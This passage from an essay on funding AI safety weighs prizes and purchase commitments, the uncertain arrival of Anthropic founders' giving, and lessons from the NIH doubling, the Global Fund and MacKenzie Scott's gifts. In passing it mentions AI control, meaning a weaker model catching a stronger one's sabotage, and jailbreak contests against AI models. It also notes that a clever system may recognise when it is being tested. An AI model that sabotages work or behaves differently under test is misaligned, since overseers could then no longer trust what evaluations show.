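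The specification was clear enough, since judges could easily tell whether a rover had moved 500 metres on the Moon. XPRIZE blamed technical and regulatory problems and the difficulty of raising money. The teams needed to pay for a spacecraft and a launch long before they could win the main prize. XPRIZE did pay over $6 million for milestones, and the teams and their parent companies raised more than $300 million from sponsors, governments and investors. XPRIZE counts this as a success because its ultimate aim was to support a commercial space industry. However, XPRIZE had an interest in describing the contest favourably, and some of those companies might have raised money without it.

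When nobody wins a prize, the sponsor keeps most of the money. Prizes therefore suit a donor who fears wasting money better than one who wants the field to use billions of dollars before powerful AI arrives. Delaney suggests that the donor could invest the prize money before paying it out and perhaps more than double it. A reader replied that this helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. An entrant who can double their own money in a year will value a £2 million prize next year no more than £1 million today.

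AI safety teams would have the same trouble paying for their work before they won a prize. The donor could also give promising teams ordinary grants, but a grantmaker would then have to choose the teams.

### Which safety goals a donor can specify

Delaney thinks prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and judges can easily check a solution. He is most hopeful about prizes for ways to verify how data centres use their chips, and thinks policy work is probably a poor fit. The table shows how well several kinds of safety work meet these two conditions. "AI control" means methods for using an AI system safely even if it may be trying to cause harm.

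| Work | A result the donor could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tool | A second laboratory gets the same scores | Whether the scores predict dangerous behaviour |
| Security audit | Testers attack an agreed list of systems, and others can repeat their findings | Weaknesses in systems that are not on the list |
| AI control | A weaker model catches a stronger one's sabotage at a fixed computing cost | Sabotage unlike the test cases |
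| Open alignment question | A panel of experts agrees that somebody has answered it | A mistake that the experts share |
| Policy advice | A government adopts it | Whether the policy did any good |

A donor who pays for an evaluation tool gets something that other people can run, though its reproducibility is much easier to check than its usefulness. A security audit is also fairly easy to specify, but the payment rule affects what the testers do. Testers paid for each weakness they find will look for many trivial ones, and testers paid a fixed fee per audit can earn it most easily by looking briefly and reporting that everything is fine.

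An open research question is harder to set a prize for because nobody knows in advance what the answer should look like. A prize for explaining a model with a currently popular technique might attract good work on that technique after researchers have found a better one. Delaney worries about this in interpretability, which could change direction within a year.

Some results are easy to check but not worth buying. *pulling on ai safety with money* proposes that experts put a price on each goal, such as $80 million for an hour's meeting between a safety researcher and the president. Anyone could confirm that the meeting took place, but the organiser would earn the money even if the president ignored everything the researcher said.

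Judges can use discretion instead of a fixed rule, but entrants then take on more risk. The same essay describes an earlier XPRIZE contest in which the organisers added rules midway and many competitors dropped out. Several finalists met the written criteria but failed the subjective judging, and XPRIZE awarded no grand prize. After an experience like that, good teams may want a much larger prize before they enter.

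One reader of Delaney's essay proposed prizes with no specification. Juries would look back at each of ten years and decide who had done most to make that year go well. Ten juries would judge each year, one a year over the following decade, and each would award $10 million. The prizes would total $1 billion and need only 100 decisions, but the last payment would come in year 20. In the meantime, teams would have to guess what a future jury would admire and find other funding.

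### What AI safety prizes have paid for

Nobody appears to have made a large purchase commitment for AI safety yet, and the prizes of 2025 and 2026 have been small. Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a 2025 newsletter, reports the results of SafeBench, a contest for new safety benchmarks. Judges divided $250,000 among eight winners from nearly 100 entries. One first prize of $50,000 went to AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents remain useful and secure under attack. Invariant Labs had developed AgentDojo with the university ETH Zurich and released it the year before the award, so the prize rewarded good work that might well have existed without it.

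Gray Swan (2025) paid $171,800 in a contest with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 AI models and succeeded 62,000 times. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* reports awards of over $100,000 to 24 creative projects, including a board game about containing AGI.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, went furthest in turning a research problem into a score. It wants to predict what an AI system would do in unusual situations by studying the numbers inside it, called weights. Testers can't try every situation, and a clever system may recognise a test. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* sets a much simpler version of this problem. Entrants receive the randomly set weights of a small network and must estimate its average output with limited computing. The prizes totalled more than $150,000.

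The organisers could set this contest only because earlier research had reduced a vague question to one with a measurable answer. Running it still took them a lot of work. They warned that entrants could cheat the program that counted computation, updated the scoring software during the first phase, and rescored the entries. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, planned to rerun each team's final entry on new networks so that no one could win by tuning a method to the public test cases.

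In August 2026, a contestant called jamesrahenry surveyed the contest's methods in *A technique census of Phase 1*. The best published entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs, whereas the Alignment Research Center had hoped for methods that worked from the weights alone. The highest-ranked entries were far more accurate, but their makers had published nothing. The survey could not establish whether these entries used a new method or partly matched random errors in the answer key. It attributed the secrecy to prizes for scores, which it said "reward silence".

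The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for ideas that improved understanding, with staff to choose the winners by reading technical write-ups. ARC Prize, an unrelated contest for more general AI, instead pays its leading entrants only if they release their solutions.

These four safety contests offered about $670,000 in total, less than a tenth of one percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to grant for AI in 2026, so they are weak evidence about what a $100 million prize would do. A commenter on Delaney's essay thought that people overestimate how much a large prize helps. He said a blog's book-review contest had found good writers, while Coefficient Giving's much larger essay prizes had been less successful. He thought organisers also need to approach possible entrants, make it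 easy to take part and give quick feedback. If he is right, the people running a large prize would have to do much of what an active grantmaker does.

### Who would write the specifications

The LessWrong essay's author asked an AI model what drafting the plan for the vaccine commitment had cost, and it estimated $1 million to $2 million, or about 0.1% of the money committed. By comparison, a grantmaker who costs $300,000 a year and directs $22 million costs about 1.4% of the money directed. Even if the estimate is several times too low, designing a very large commitment costs little per dollar moved.

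Running a commitment takes more people. Gavi provided a secretariat for the vaccine commitment, the World Bank handled the money, UNICEF managed the purchasing, and consultants evaluated the results. It was also slow to start. The working group that turned the idea into a practical proposal reported in 2005, and the first manufacturers signed contracts in 2010. At that pace, if donors began planning an AI safety commitment in January 2027, the first contracts would come in 2032. A contest can be much quicker. AIcrowd opened the warm-up round of the estimation challenge in May 2026 and scheduled the final results for October.

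The people who write a specification must understand the subject well enough to foresee how entrants could meet it without doing anything useful. Many would come from the small group of senior researchers already in demand as mentors. donychristie proposes that the OpenAI Foundation spend only a small fraction of its money for the first two or three years, while it builds the forecasting, auditing and other systems it would need to spend the rest well.

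Donors could pay for some of this preparation now. A few million dollars might cover several draft specifications and a small trial of each, so that organisers could find loopholes before the prizes were large. Drafts for hardware and security are the most likely to stay useful, because the goals there will probably be the same when the money arrives. Drafts for fast-moving research areas might need rewriting before use.

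## The case against building ahead of the money

Trained managers, new grantmakers and draft prize specifications lose much of their value if the new money never reaches AI safety. A sceptic can agree that the field is short of people and still think that current donors should fund research now and let the new donors fund growth once they start giving.

### Money that may come late or go elsewhere

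Anthropic's listing prospectus describes the founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, Canelakes reports. The timing and recipients are still uncertain, and the founders could give through private foundations or donor-advised funds (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). They could therefore fulfil their promise years before a working charity received any money.

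Going back on such a public promise would be embarrassing, so delay seems more likely than withdrawal. Very rich people usually give slowly. Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly, quoted in Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), puts their usual rate at about 1.2% of assets a year. If the founders gave away 1.2% of their original shares each year, they would take about 67 years to give away 80%.

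Anthropic's donors may give faster. Founders often keep shares to retain control of a company, but Anthropic's founders vote together through a special share. According to Sataua, each can give away 98% of their ordinary stake and still help decide that vote. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of danger around AI to make these donors act more urgently. Adam Nash also expects them to give quickly, but he runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff.

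The pledge's value has also changed a great deal in a few weeks. In late October, Sataua valued it at about $79 billion, using the price from Anthropic's last private funding round. At the listing price it was worth $112 billion. The shares then fell as low as $73.85 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026), which would make the pledge worth about $100 billion. On 4 December they reached $124.17, which would make it worth $168 billion, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 that morning (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026).

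The price could be lower again by the time most donors can sell. Anthropic's offering covered only about 6% of its shares. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. The funds will have finished buying months before the lock-up ends and far more shares come on to the market. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, thinks insider sales and the end of the lock-up could decide whether the recent gains last.

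Anthropic also has to keep growing to meet its commitments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's promised spending on computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Growth slowed in the third quarter, though Mowshowitz thought it was probably picking up again.

Even so, the share price matters much less than the payout rate. Lowering the payout rate from Ransohoff's 10% to Allardice's 1.2% would reduce yearly giving as much as a fall in the share price from $83 to about $10.

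The money may also go to other causes. Canelakes lists some of Anthropic's commitments: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, $50 million for charities around San Francisco, and $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last is close to AI safety, and it makes up 9% of the $440 million total. Employees may choose very differently from their employer. Many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give, but its supporters also care about animals. The Information describes philanthropies courting these donors for causes as obscure as shrimp welfare.

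People who became rich by working at an AI company may also prefer technical research to campaigns that would restrict AI companies. A group that expanded its lobbying in 2027 could then find that almost none of the money was available for lobbying, even though plenty of new funding had reached AI safety.

### Geneva Global's reply to the enthusiasm

In an August 2026 response to Ransohoff's essay, the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global compared excitement about AI money to a fad diet, with some truth and a lot of exaggeration. Fundraisers had been just as excited about the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth, and later about donor-advised funds and the novelist MacKenzie Scott's large gifts. Geneva Global expected the new donors to pay out at a rate closer to the usual one than Ransohoff's.

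In support, it quoted the journalist Michael Kavate, who could find almost no major billionaires except Scott and the retail magnate Chuck Feeney who had consistently spent at least 10% of their fortunes each year. The comparison is a little unfair to Ransohoff, whose 10% applies only to money that people already intend to give away, but it still makes 10% look optimistic for a large group of donors.

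Geneva Global worried most about what charities could lose by pursuing these donors. A charity could court one for 18 months or more and get nothing. A director who spent one day a week on it would lose about 78 working days over 18 months. The charity might also neglect its other donors, which is dangerous because any donor can leave, as many international development organisations learned in 2025 when the American aid agency USAID suddenly collapsed.

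This advice fits AI safety less well than it fits most causes. An AI safety group has few other donors to neglect, and Geneva Global itself expects the new donors to favour effective altruism. A safety group that approaches an Anthropic employee is much more likely to succeed than an opera company would be.

Geneva Global also thinks the charitable sector has too many start-ups and pilot projects, and wants more funders to combine similar organisations and give them good shared business services. That is nearly the opposite of Kidd's view that AI safety needs more founders. A field of about 1,400 people probably has few research groups worth merging, but its 20 or so research fellowships might well share admissions and operations staff. That would save money whether or not the new donors appeared.

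### Stranded organisations and careers

If a group expands in expectation of money that never comes, it can't keep paying for its new staff, offices and programmes. Critics usually cite the FTX Future Fund, which greatly increased the money available for AI safety in 2022 and disappeared when FTX collapsed that November. People had left paid jobs to start safety organisations, and after the collapse more people were competing for roughly the same amount of money as before the fund existed.

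Established groups suffer as well. If the field grew from 1,400 people to 2,000 while its grants stayed at $1 billion a year, average funding per person would fall from about $700,000 to $500,000. Funders would have to raise their funding bar, and some organisations that had managed well before the expansion would lose their grants.

A delay in funding can do as much damage as a cancellation. A group that doubles its staff in January 2027 and has enough cash for a year must find a new donor by January 2028. If an Anthropic employee moves shares into a donor-advised fund in May 2027 and takes two years to choose recipients, the group will have closed before the money arrives.

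The people who bear these risks often don't make the decision to expand. A donor who supports ten new organisations can accept that six will fail. The founder of one of the six may have left a career or moved to another country, and a student who chose a specialised degree because employers in the field expected to hire may graduate just as hiring stops. Donors who consider only the money they might lose will be too willing to fund expansion.

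### How plenty can lower quality

Some of the sceptics' worries apply even if the money arrives on time. When a field's income grows faster than its ability to judge projects, funders have reason to rely on each other, because backing a group that others already support feels safe and saves an investigation. Suppose three funders each have a 70% chance of judging a proposal correctly. If they judge independently and go with the majority, they will be right 78% of the time. If two of them copy the third, they will be right 70% of the time, and an outsider will still see three funders in agreement.

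Hurried grantmakers also tend to favour proposals that are easy to understand. An organisation with a familiar structure and well-known advisers is quicker to assess than an unusual researcher who wants six months to try something new. The quality of the writing is a poor guide to which of them deserves the money, particularly now that anyone can use a language model to produce a fluent proposal.

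More funders can mean more work for the people they fund. If a director has to meet eight new donors, answer each one's questions and describe the same project differently to each, the director has less time for the work that much of the extra money is meant to pay for. The most promising founders would probably suffer most, since every donor will want to talk to them.

Pressure to spend can also lower standards. If donors believe that powerful AI is close, leaving money unspent looks negligent, and a grant that would have failed a calm review can pass because nobody has a better idea. Coefficient Giving's faster decisions in 2026 may have been a sensible response to a long queue, but outsiders would find it hard to tell that apart from a drop in standards. Funders also publish little about why they made a grant and how it turned out, so new grantmakers could easily repeat old mistakes.

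A richer field may also attract people who care more about the money than the mission. Suppose 200 committed people and 20 uncommitted people apply for jobs, and employers hire all of the committed applicants and a quarter of the uncommitted ones. Only 5 of the 205 hires are uncommitted. If higher salaries attract another 400 uncommitted applicants and employers screen just as well, they hire 105 uncommitted people, about a third of the new total. These people might do good technical work, but they would have less reason to abandon a well-funded project that was not reducing any risk.

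Nobody has measured how common such people are in AI safety, and needing a salary doesn't mean someone is one of them. Only 30% of alumni told MATS they would have joined without a stipend, but many of the rest presumably needed the income. Low pay also selects for people with savings or rich parents.

### When building early still pays

Uncertain money doesn't by itself make capacity spending a mistake. It depends on what the capacity is worth in each case. Let B be the value of the capacity if the money comes, R its value if the money doesn't come, and D the value of spending the same amount on direct work today. If p is the probability that the money comes, building is better when

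pB + (1 − p)R > D.

If B is greater than D and R is less than D, the break-even probability is (D − R) / (B − R). If R is at least as large as D, the donor should build however unlikely the money is, because the capacity would be worth having even without it.

The table uses illustrative numbers, with D set at 1 and each kind of capacity worth twice as much as direct work if the money comes. The kinds of capacity differ only in R. If the money doesn't come, a general training programme keeps most of its value because a field of any size needs good managers and researchers. A team for one specialised purpose, such as running very large prizes, would have little to do. A long lease on a large office can have negative value because the tenant has to keep paying rent.

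| Spending | B | R | Break-even probability | Expected value at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training programme | 2 | 0.8 | 17% | 1.16 |
| Specialised team | 2 | 0.2 | 44% | 0.74 |
| Large ten-year lease | 2 | −0.5 | 60% | 0.25 |

The probability p must account for every condition that has to be met. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the new donors give soon enough, a 50% chance that they then give a large share to AI safety, and a 75% chance that some of this share goes to the kind of work in question. Multiplying these gives 30%. At that probability, the training programme is a better use of money than direct work, but the team and the lease are clearly worse.

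So doubts about whether the money will come are a strong argument against the lease but a weak one against training. Concerns about quality are a more serious objection to training, because lower quality would reduce B. If crowded supervision and careless hiring reduced B from 2 to 1.2, the break-even probability for the training programme would rise from 17% to 50%. If they reduced B below 1, then on these figures the donor should not pay for training even if the money were certain to come.

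The probability may need adjusting in the other direction if the money and the danger tend to rise together. For example, the money might not come because AI progress stalls and Anthropic's shares crash. Safety work would then be less urgent, so a wasted year of preparation would matter less. If outcomes without the money were only half as important as outcomes with it, a 30% chance of the money arriving would count as about 46%, just enough to justify the specialised team. This wouldn't apply if the money failed to come because the founders changed their minds, or because a rival overtook Anthropic and AI stayed just as dangerous.

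The formula also leaves out the option of building a little now and deciding on the rest later. A donor will know much more by the summer of 2027, when many employees will have been able to give for a few weeks. Anything quick to buy can therefore wait until then.

### Hedges

Most of the ways to limit these risks either raise R or let a group stop before it has spent everything.

A reserve gives a group time to find another donor, but it has to grow with the group's spending. A group that spends $3 million a year and holds $3 million can survive for a year without income. If it doubles its spending and adds nothing to the reserve, it can survive for six months. Since most of the new money won't be available until the middle of 2027 and donors may take a year to choose recipients, a group that expands this winter might want 18 months of cash. However, money held in reserve doesn't fund research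 in the meantime.

Donors can also take on some of the staff's risk. Suppose a group hires ten people at a total cost of $250,000 each per year. A donor could promise to cover six months of those costs if no later funding appears. The promise would cost at most $1.25 million, and nothing if the money came. Candidates with mortgages or secure jobs elsewhere might then accept posts they would otherwise turn down.

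A group could also hire in stages. It could recruit one experienced manager now, then prepare job descriptions and interview candidates, and make the remaining offers only when a donor has signed a grant agreement. A rise in Anthropic's share price should not be enough, because it makes donors richer without committing them to give. The group could treat its office lease the same way, by signing for one year with a right to extend. Such a lease costs more per month, which might reduce B from 2 to 1.8, but if it raised R from −0.5 to 0.5, the break-even probability would fall from 60% to 38%.

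Having several funders protects a safety group less if their wealth depends on the same industry. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit last year. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, was an early investor too, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is nearly all OpenAI stock. A group with grants from all three could lose much of its income in a single AI crash. Government contracts, fees for security testing and donors from other industries would protect it better, though they may be harder to get and may pull the group towards other work.

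The best hedge is to build capacity that would be useful even if the funding increase doesn't come. A research manager can improve a small group as well as a large one, and a person trained in information security can find work outside AI safety if the grants stop. Experienced managers from other fields are particularly safe hires because they can usually return to those fields. A new organisation can start as a six-month project inside an existing one, so that if it fails, its staff still have jobs and there is no legal entity to close.

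## What happened when other fields received sudden money

Reserves, staged hiring and short leases all have drawbacks, so a donor should fund them only if rapid growth in funding does damage. American medical research, military research, foreign aid and ordinary charities have all received large sums quickly, and there is some evidence of the effects in each case.

### A doubled budget for medical research

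In 1998 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, spent about $14 billion. Its supporters in Congress wanted to double that over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose to do it in five, and by 2003 the budget had reached $27 billion. After inflation the rise was 76%, or about 12% a year. Growth then fell to 3% in 2004, 2.2% in 2005 and zero in the next two years, so by 2007 inflation had cut the budget's value by 6.6% from its 2004 level.

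*What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) used grant records and surveys of scientists to study what happened. The table adds up the paper's figures for R01 grants, which let a scientist run an independent laboratory.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
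| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

During the doubling, applications and awards rose together, so an applicant's chances hardly changed. Afterwards, applications kept rising while awards fell by 19% in three years. By 2006, NIH was making fewer of these awards than before the doubling began. One reason is that the average award for a new project had grown from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006. NIH grants also run for several years, so when the budget went flat, NIH was still paying for grants made at the peak.

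Scientists responded to rejection by applying more often. In 2003, 51% of newly funded projects had succeeded on the first attempt, but by 2007 only 28% had. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a simple model in which a scientist needs one grant and can submit up to two proposals. A scientist who is almost certain to win submits one, but adds a second as insurance when awards become scarcer. Proposals therefore increase when there is less money to award, and the scientists who should be reviewing them are busy writing their own.

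The US National Science Foundation raised its average award by 72% between 1997 and 2006, partly so that scientists could spend less time on proposals. But proposals rose by 58% while the number of awards rose by only 13%, so the success rate fell from 30% to 21%. AI safety funders are also making larger grants to save time, but openly offering large sums may attract enough new applicants to restore the backlog.

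### Who bore the cost

Much of the growth in laboratories came from postdocs, recent PhDs who do much of the hands-on work under a senior scientist. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18% during the doubling, while senior life science faculty grew by 13% and the number of principal investigators, the scientists in charge of grants, barely changed. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic posts. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group of the 2000s could expect to do the same.

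Biomedical science had been adding postdocs faster than permanent posts since the 1980s, before the NIH budget doubled. The average age at which a scientist won a first R01 grant rose from 37 in the mid-1980s to almost 43 by 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen criticize NIH for not using its great deal of new money to improve young researchers' prospects.

Researchers struggled to find clear evidence that doubling the NIH budget had produced more science. American biomedical publications grew at about the same steady rate as before. One comparison of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one found that winning had a small effect on how much they published, although the effect was larger for younger scientists. Some of those who missed may have found money elsewhere, so the small effect doesn't prove that the research would have happened without NIH. Paper counts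 are also a poor measure of quality, and nobody knows what biomedical science would have produced if the budget had grown more slowly. Most biomedical scientists believed that the money had helped a lot.

### Why a fast rise leaves too many trainees

Freeman and Van Reenen borrow a model that economists use for factories and machines. The number of working scientists this year is last year's number, less those who left, plus those who have just finished training:

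K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ)K(t − 1)

Here K is the number of scientists, I is the number of newly trained ones and δ is the share who leave each year.

A field of 1,000 scientists that loses 5% of them each year needs 50 new people a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in five years by adding a net 200 a year, it must train 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth, because there are more leavers to replace as it grows. In the sixth year it needs only 100 to stay at 2,000, so nearly two-thirds of the training places are surplus even though nobody has cut the budget.

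If the field grows over 20 years instead, it trains 100 people in the first year and about 148 in the last, then drops back to 100 a year. The slower path should also be less disruptive. If the disruption in a year rises with the square of the number of people added, as economists often assume, adding 200 people a year for five years causes four times as much disruption as adding 50 a year for 20 years.

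Gradual growth looks better in the model because the model has no deadline for reaching 2,000. Medical research can reasonably grow slowly, but a donor who expects powerful AI within five years would get only 250 extra people by then on the slow path, and might sensibly accept the disruption of faster growth. That growth would still lead to a surplus of trainees, who would have to deal with the consequences.

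### When the money goes into pay

A field can also spend more without getting any more research. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that if scientists are the only input, spending equals the number of scientists multiplied by their average pay. Training a scientist takes years, so the number is nearly fixed in the short run. An employer can hire more scientists by outbidding another, but this doesn't increase the total, so the extra money ends up in salaries.

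The share of a funding increase that goes into higher pay depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when their pay rises by 1%. If the elasticity is ε, a fraction 1/(1 + ε) of a small increase in spending goes into higher pay. The table shows what happens if spending doubles.

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Rise in number of researchers |
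|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 15% | 74% |

The best-known estimate comes from Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which compared federal research spending with scientists' and engineers' pay in a national survey. Romer cites the example of a military build-up between 1980 and 1984. It raised federal research spending by 11% relative to the size of the economy, which by Goolsbee's estimates raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Estimates of what research spending achieves usually ignore such pay increases and, by Goolsbee's calculation, may be 30% to 50% too high as a result.

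The pattern across occupations supports Goolsbee's explanation, although pay and public spending can rise together for other reasons, such as a boom in the industries that employ engineers. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), which described the study for a business audience, aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained, but not mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work.

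Goolsbee also argued that public money crowds out private research, since companies without government contracts have to match the higher salaries. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) later found evidence of the opposite in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, which studied industries across rich countries and individual firms in France. Because governments may favour industries that are growing anyway, the study relied on changes in research spending that resulted from defence budgets. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by 5% to 6%. According to an earlier summary quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, the rise reflected more research jobs as well as higher labour costs.

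A surge in funding may first raise pay and then draw in more people, but the effect on pay does not always fade. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, followed Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004 and found that a 10% increase in the share of research wages covered by a tax incentive raised those wages by about 2% at first and 2.4% in the long run.

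Some of the new scientists and engineers in America came from abroad. Romer reports that between 1986 and 1995 the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded to foreigners rose from 4,500 to 9,000 a year, while the number awarded to citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. Foreign-born researchers also made up much of the increase in postdocs during the NIH doubling, and about half of them had earned their doctorates overseas. A field that needs people quickly does best to recruit those whom others have already trained.

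The supply of AI safety researchers probably responds to funding differently at different levels of experience. Programmes such as MATS turn away most of their applicants, so a funder could hire many more beginners at today's salaries. But hardly anyone can supervise them, and extra money for senior researchers will mostly raise their pay unless it attracts people from outside the field. It might attract them from AI companies, which employ many people with the right technical skills. A nonprofit that hires one of these people increases the number of researchers working on safety, as its donors wanted, even though the total number of AI researchers stays the same. Goolsbee's result is therefore a better guide to the pay of experienced mentors than to the effect of funding on the field as a whole.

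### Health grants that countries could not spend

Governments and other donors launched the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002 to raise money and pay it out quickly. Critics doubted that poor countries had the staff and systems to use the money. By its fifth year the Fund had approved $6.8 billion for 448 programmes in 136 countries and paid out just over $3 billion, according to Radelet and Siddiqi (2007). Many grants still had years to run, so delay explains at most part of the gap.

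*The Global Fund* (2004), a study in *The Lancet*, describes some early trouble with the committees that countries formed quickly to write proposals. Members often represented their constituencies badly, and late guidance from the Fund left them unsure of their role. The people interviewed worried most about whether recipients could meet the performance conditions that the Fund set for releasing money. AI safety donors who protect their money by paying in instalments could create the same difficulty, because groups need staff to show that they have met the conditions.

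Contrary to what the critics expected, poor countries tended to use their grants faster than richer ones in a regression on the Fund's public payment records from 2003 to 2005. So did countries whose health systems were weak for their level of income. Political stability was also associated with faster use, and the size of the grant and the delay before the first payment mattered too. Poor countries may have more urgent uses for the money. A donor could not have predicted from income or existing infrastructure alone which countries would struggle to use their grants.

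These results show how fast the money moved, not how many patients it helped. The Fund's own measure has the same weakness. Aidspan, which monitors the Fund, explains that the Fund defines absorptive capacity as the share of a grant's budget that the recipient spends. By that measure, a country that hurries to spend its last million on poor training courses scores better than one that returns the money.

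The Fund still had trouble getting money spent as it prepared for its 2020 to 2022 grants. Aidspan found the worst problems in unstable countries, government-run grants and grants that bought relatively few commodities. Drugs and mosquito nets are easy to order in bulk, but training health workers or improving a data system takes local staff. African delegations told Aidspan that staff shortages, slow procurement, poor data and badly built facilities all held spending back. They also said one late payment could put a programme so far behind that it could not catch up before the grant expired.

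Studies of foreign aid often find that each extra dollar adds less to economic growth as aid becomes larger relative to the economy, but they disagree about the point at which more aid stops helping. Donors often give more to countries in crisis, which makes aid look less useful than it is, and much aid was never meant to produce growth. These findings are a reason to expect a limit on how much money AI safety can use well, but they don't show where that limit is.

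### Large gifts that charities spent slowly

MacKenzie Scott, whose money comes from Amazon shares, gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations in five years. Most of the gifts came as a surprise, and recipients could spend them on anything, at any speed. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group that advises foundations, followed the recipients for three years. In the first year, 277 of the more than 700 charities it surveyed replied, and 73% of those 277 said they were hiring (Fortune, 2022).

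*Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), the final and much larger survey, received replies from 813 recipients, or 43% of those asked. The median charity had 50 staff. The median gift was $5 million, equal to 77% of the charity's budget the year before. At that ratio, a research group with a $3 million budget would have received about $2.3 million without warning.

More than 80% of recipients reported no challenges in receiving or using the gift, and only 2% reported a major one. Half said that raising other money had become easier, while 13% said it had become harder. About two-thirds had used the gift to add staff, and the median organisation added two. Ten of the 477 organisations that answered a question about those posts had failed to keep them.

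The researchers also compared recipients' tax filings with those of similar charities that Scott had not funded. Two years after the gift, recipients' spending had grown by nearly 50%, against about 25% for the others, and they held twice as many months of expenses in reserve.

Charities handled MacKenzie Scott's sudden gifts mainly by spending them slowly, which kept their growth gradual. Those that received gifts in 2020 had spent a median of 60% by the middle of 2024, and those that received them in 2021 had spent 40%. More than a third of all recipients planned to make the money last at least six years. If a typical charity with a $7 million annual budget spends $5 million over five years, its annual budget rises by 14%. Adding two people to a staff of 50 increases it by 4%.

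### How far to trust the study of Scott's gifts

Scott's advisers picked organisations with stable finances, experienced leaders and a record of results, so the recipients' good experience does not show that an average charity would do as well. The comparison of tax filings doesn't solve this. It matched charities by budget, cause and sources of income, but the ones Scott chose might have grown faster even without her money. The filings for two years after the gift also cover only 512 organisations, fewer than half of those the analysis started with.

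Like other surveys about generous gifts, this one may understate problems, because leaders who hope for another gift have little reason to complain. The researchers checked whether size or location affected who replied, but they could not check whether charities in difficulty were less likely to answer, and charities that had closed could not answer at all. The researchers' employer had also received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study.

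Foundations are much more worried than recipients about a funding cliff, a sudden drop in income once a gift is gone. In a separate survey of 243 foundation leaders, 62% of those asked about drawbacks named this risk. One leader claimed to have seen many organisations "killed by the large gift". Among recipients, 7% expected a lot of difficulty in covering continuing costs, 21% expected some and 12% weren't sure. Those funded in 2020 were no more worried than the rest, but the typical charity in that group still had 40% of its gift left. The cliff has not happened, partly because most of these charities have not yet spent all the money.

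### Short of people or short of cash

An organisation short of cash already knows how it would spend more. It has a waiting list, an old building or a good programme that runs in only one county, and it can hire nurses, teachers or accountants from a large labour market, so money solves most of its problem. In a field short of trained people, organisations may each have a sensible plan that needs the same few experts, and the plans cannot all succeed.

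Scott gave away $3.8 billion a year, about as much as AI safety would gain in the high case ($3.7 billion). Her gifts barely affected the market for charity workers, but the same sum would completely change the market for safety researchers because the field is so much smaller. Her gifts made up well under 1% of American charitable giving. If the survey is representative, half of her 2,000 recipients had at least 50 staff, so together they employed at least 50,000 people and probably many more. AI safety employs perhaps 1,400.

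In the high case, the field as a whole would look more like NIH's laboratories or Goolsbee's physicists than like Scott's charities. In the low case, with $400 million a year, the resemblance is weaker, because philanthropic funding would rise by only a quarter and the field has recently grown that fast. In either case, a single organisation could still be in the position of one of Scott's charities. A safety group with a good manager, a list of candidates it could not afford and permission to spend over five years would probably do well with a surprise gift. But if fifty such groups received gifts in the same month, they would be competing for many of the same candidates.

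The Global Fund's experience shows that what a grant buys also matters. Even a country with few trained staff could use money for medicines. Some AI safety spending is similar, such as security equipment or prizes for finished work, and it will be easier to increase than spending that takes up senior researchers' time.

### How fast is too fast

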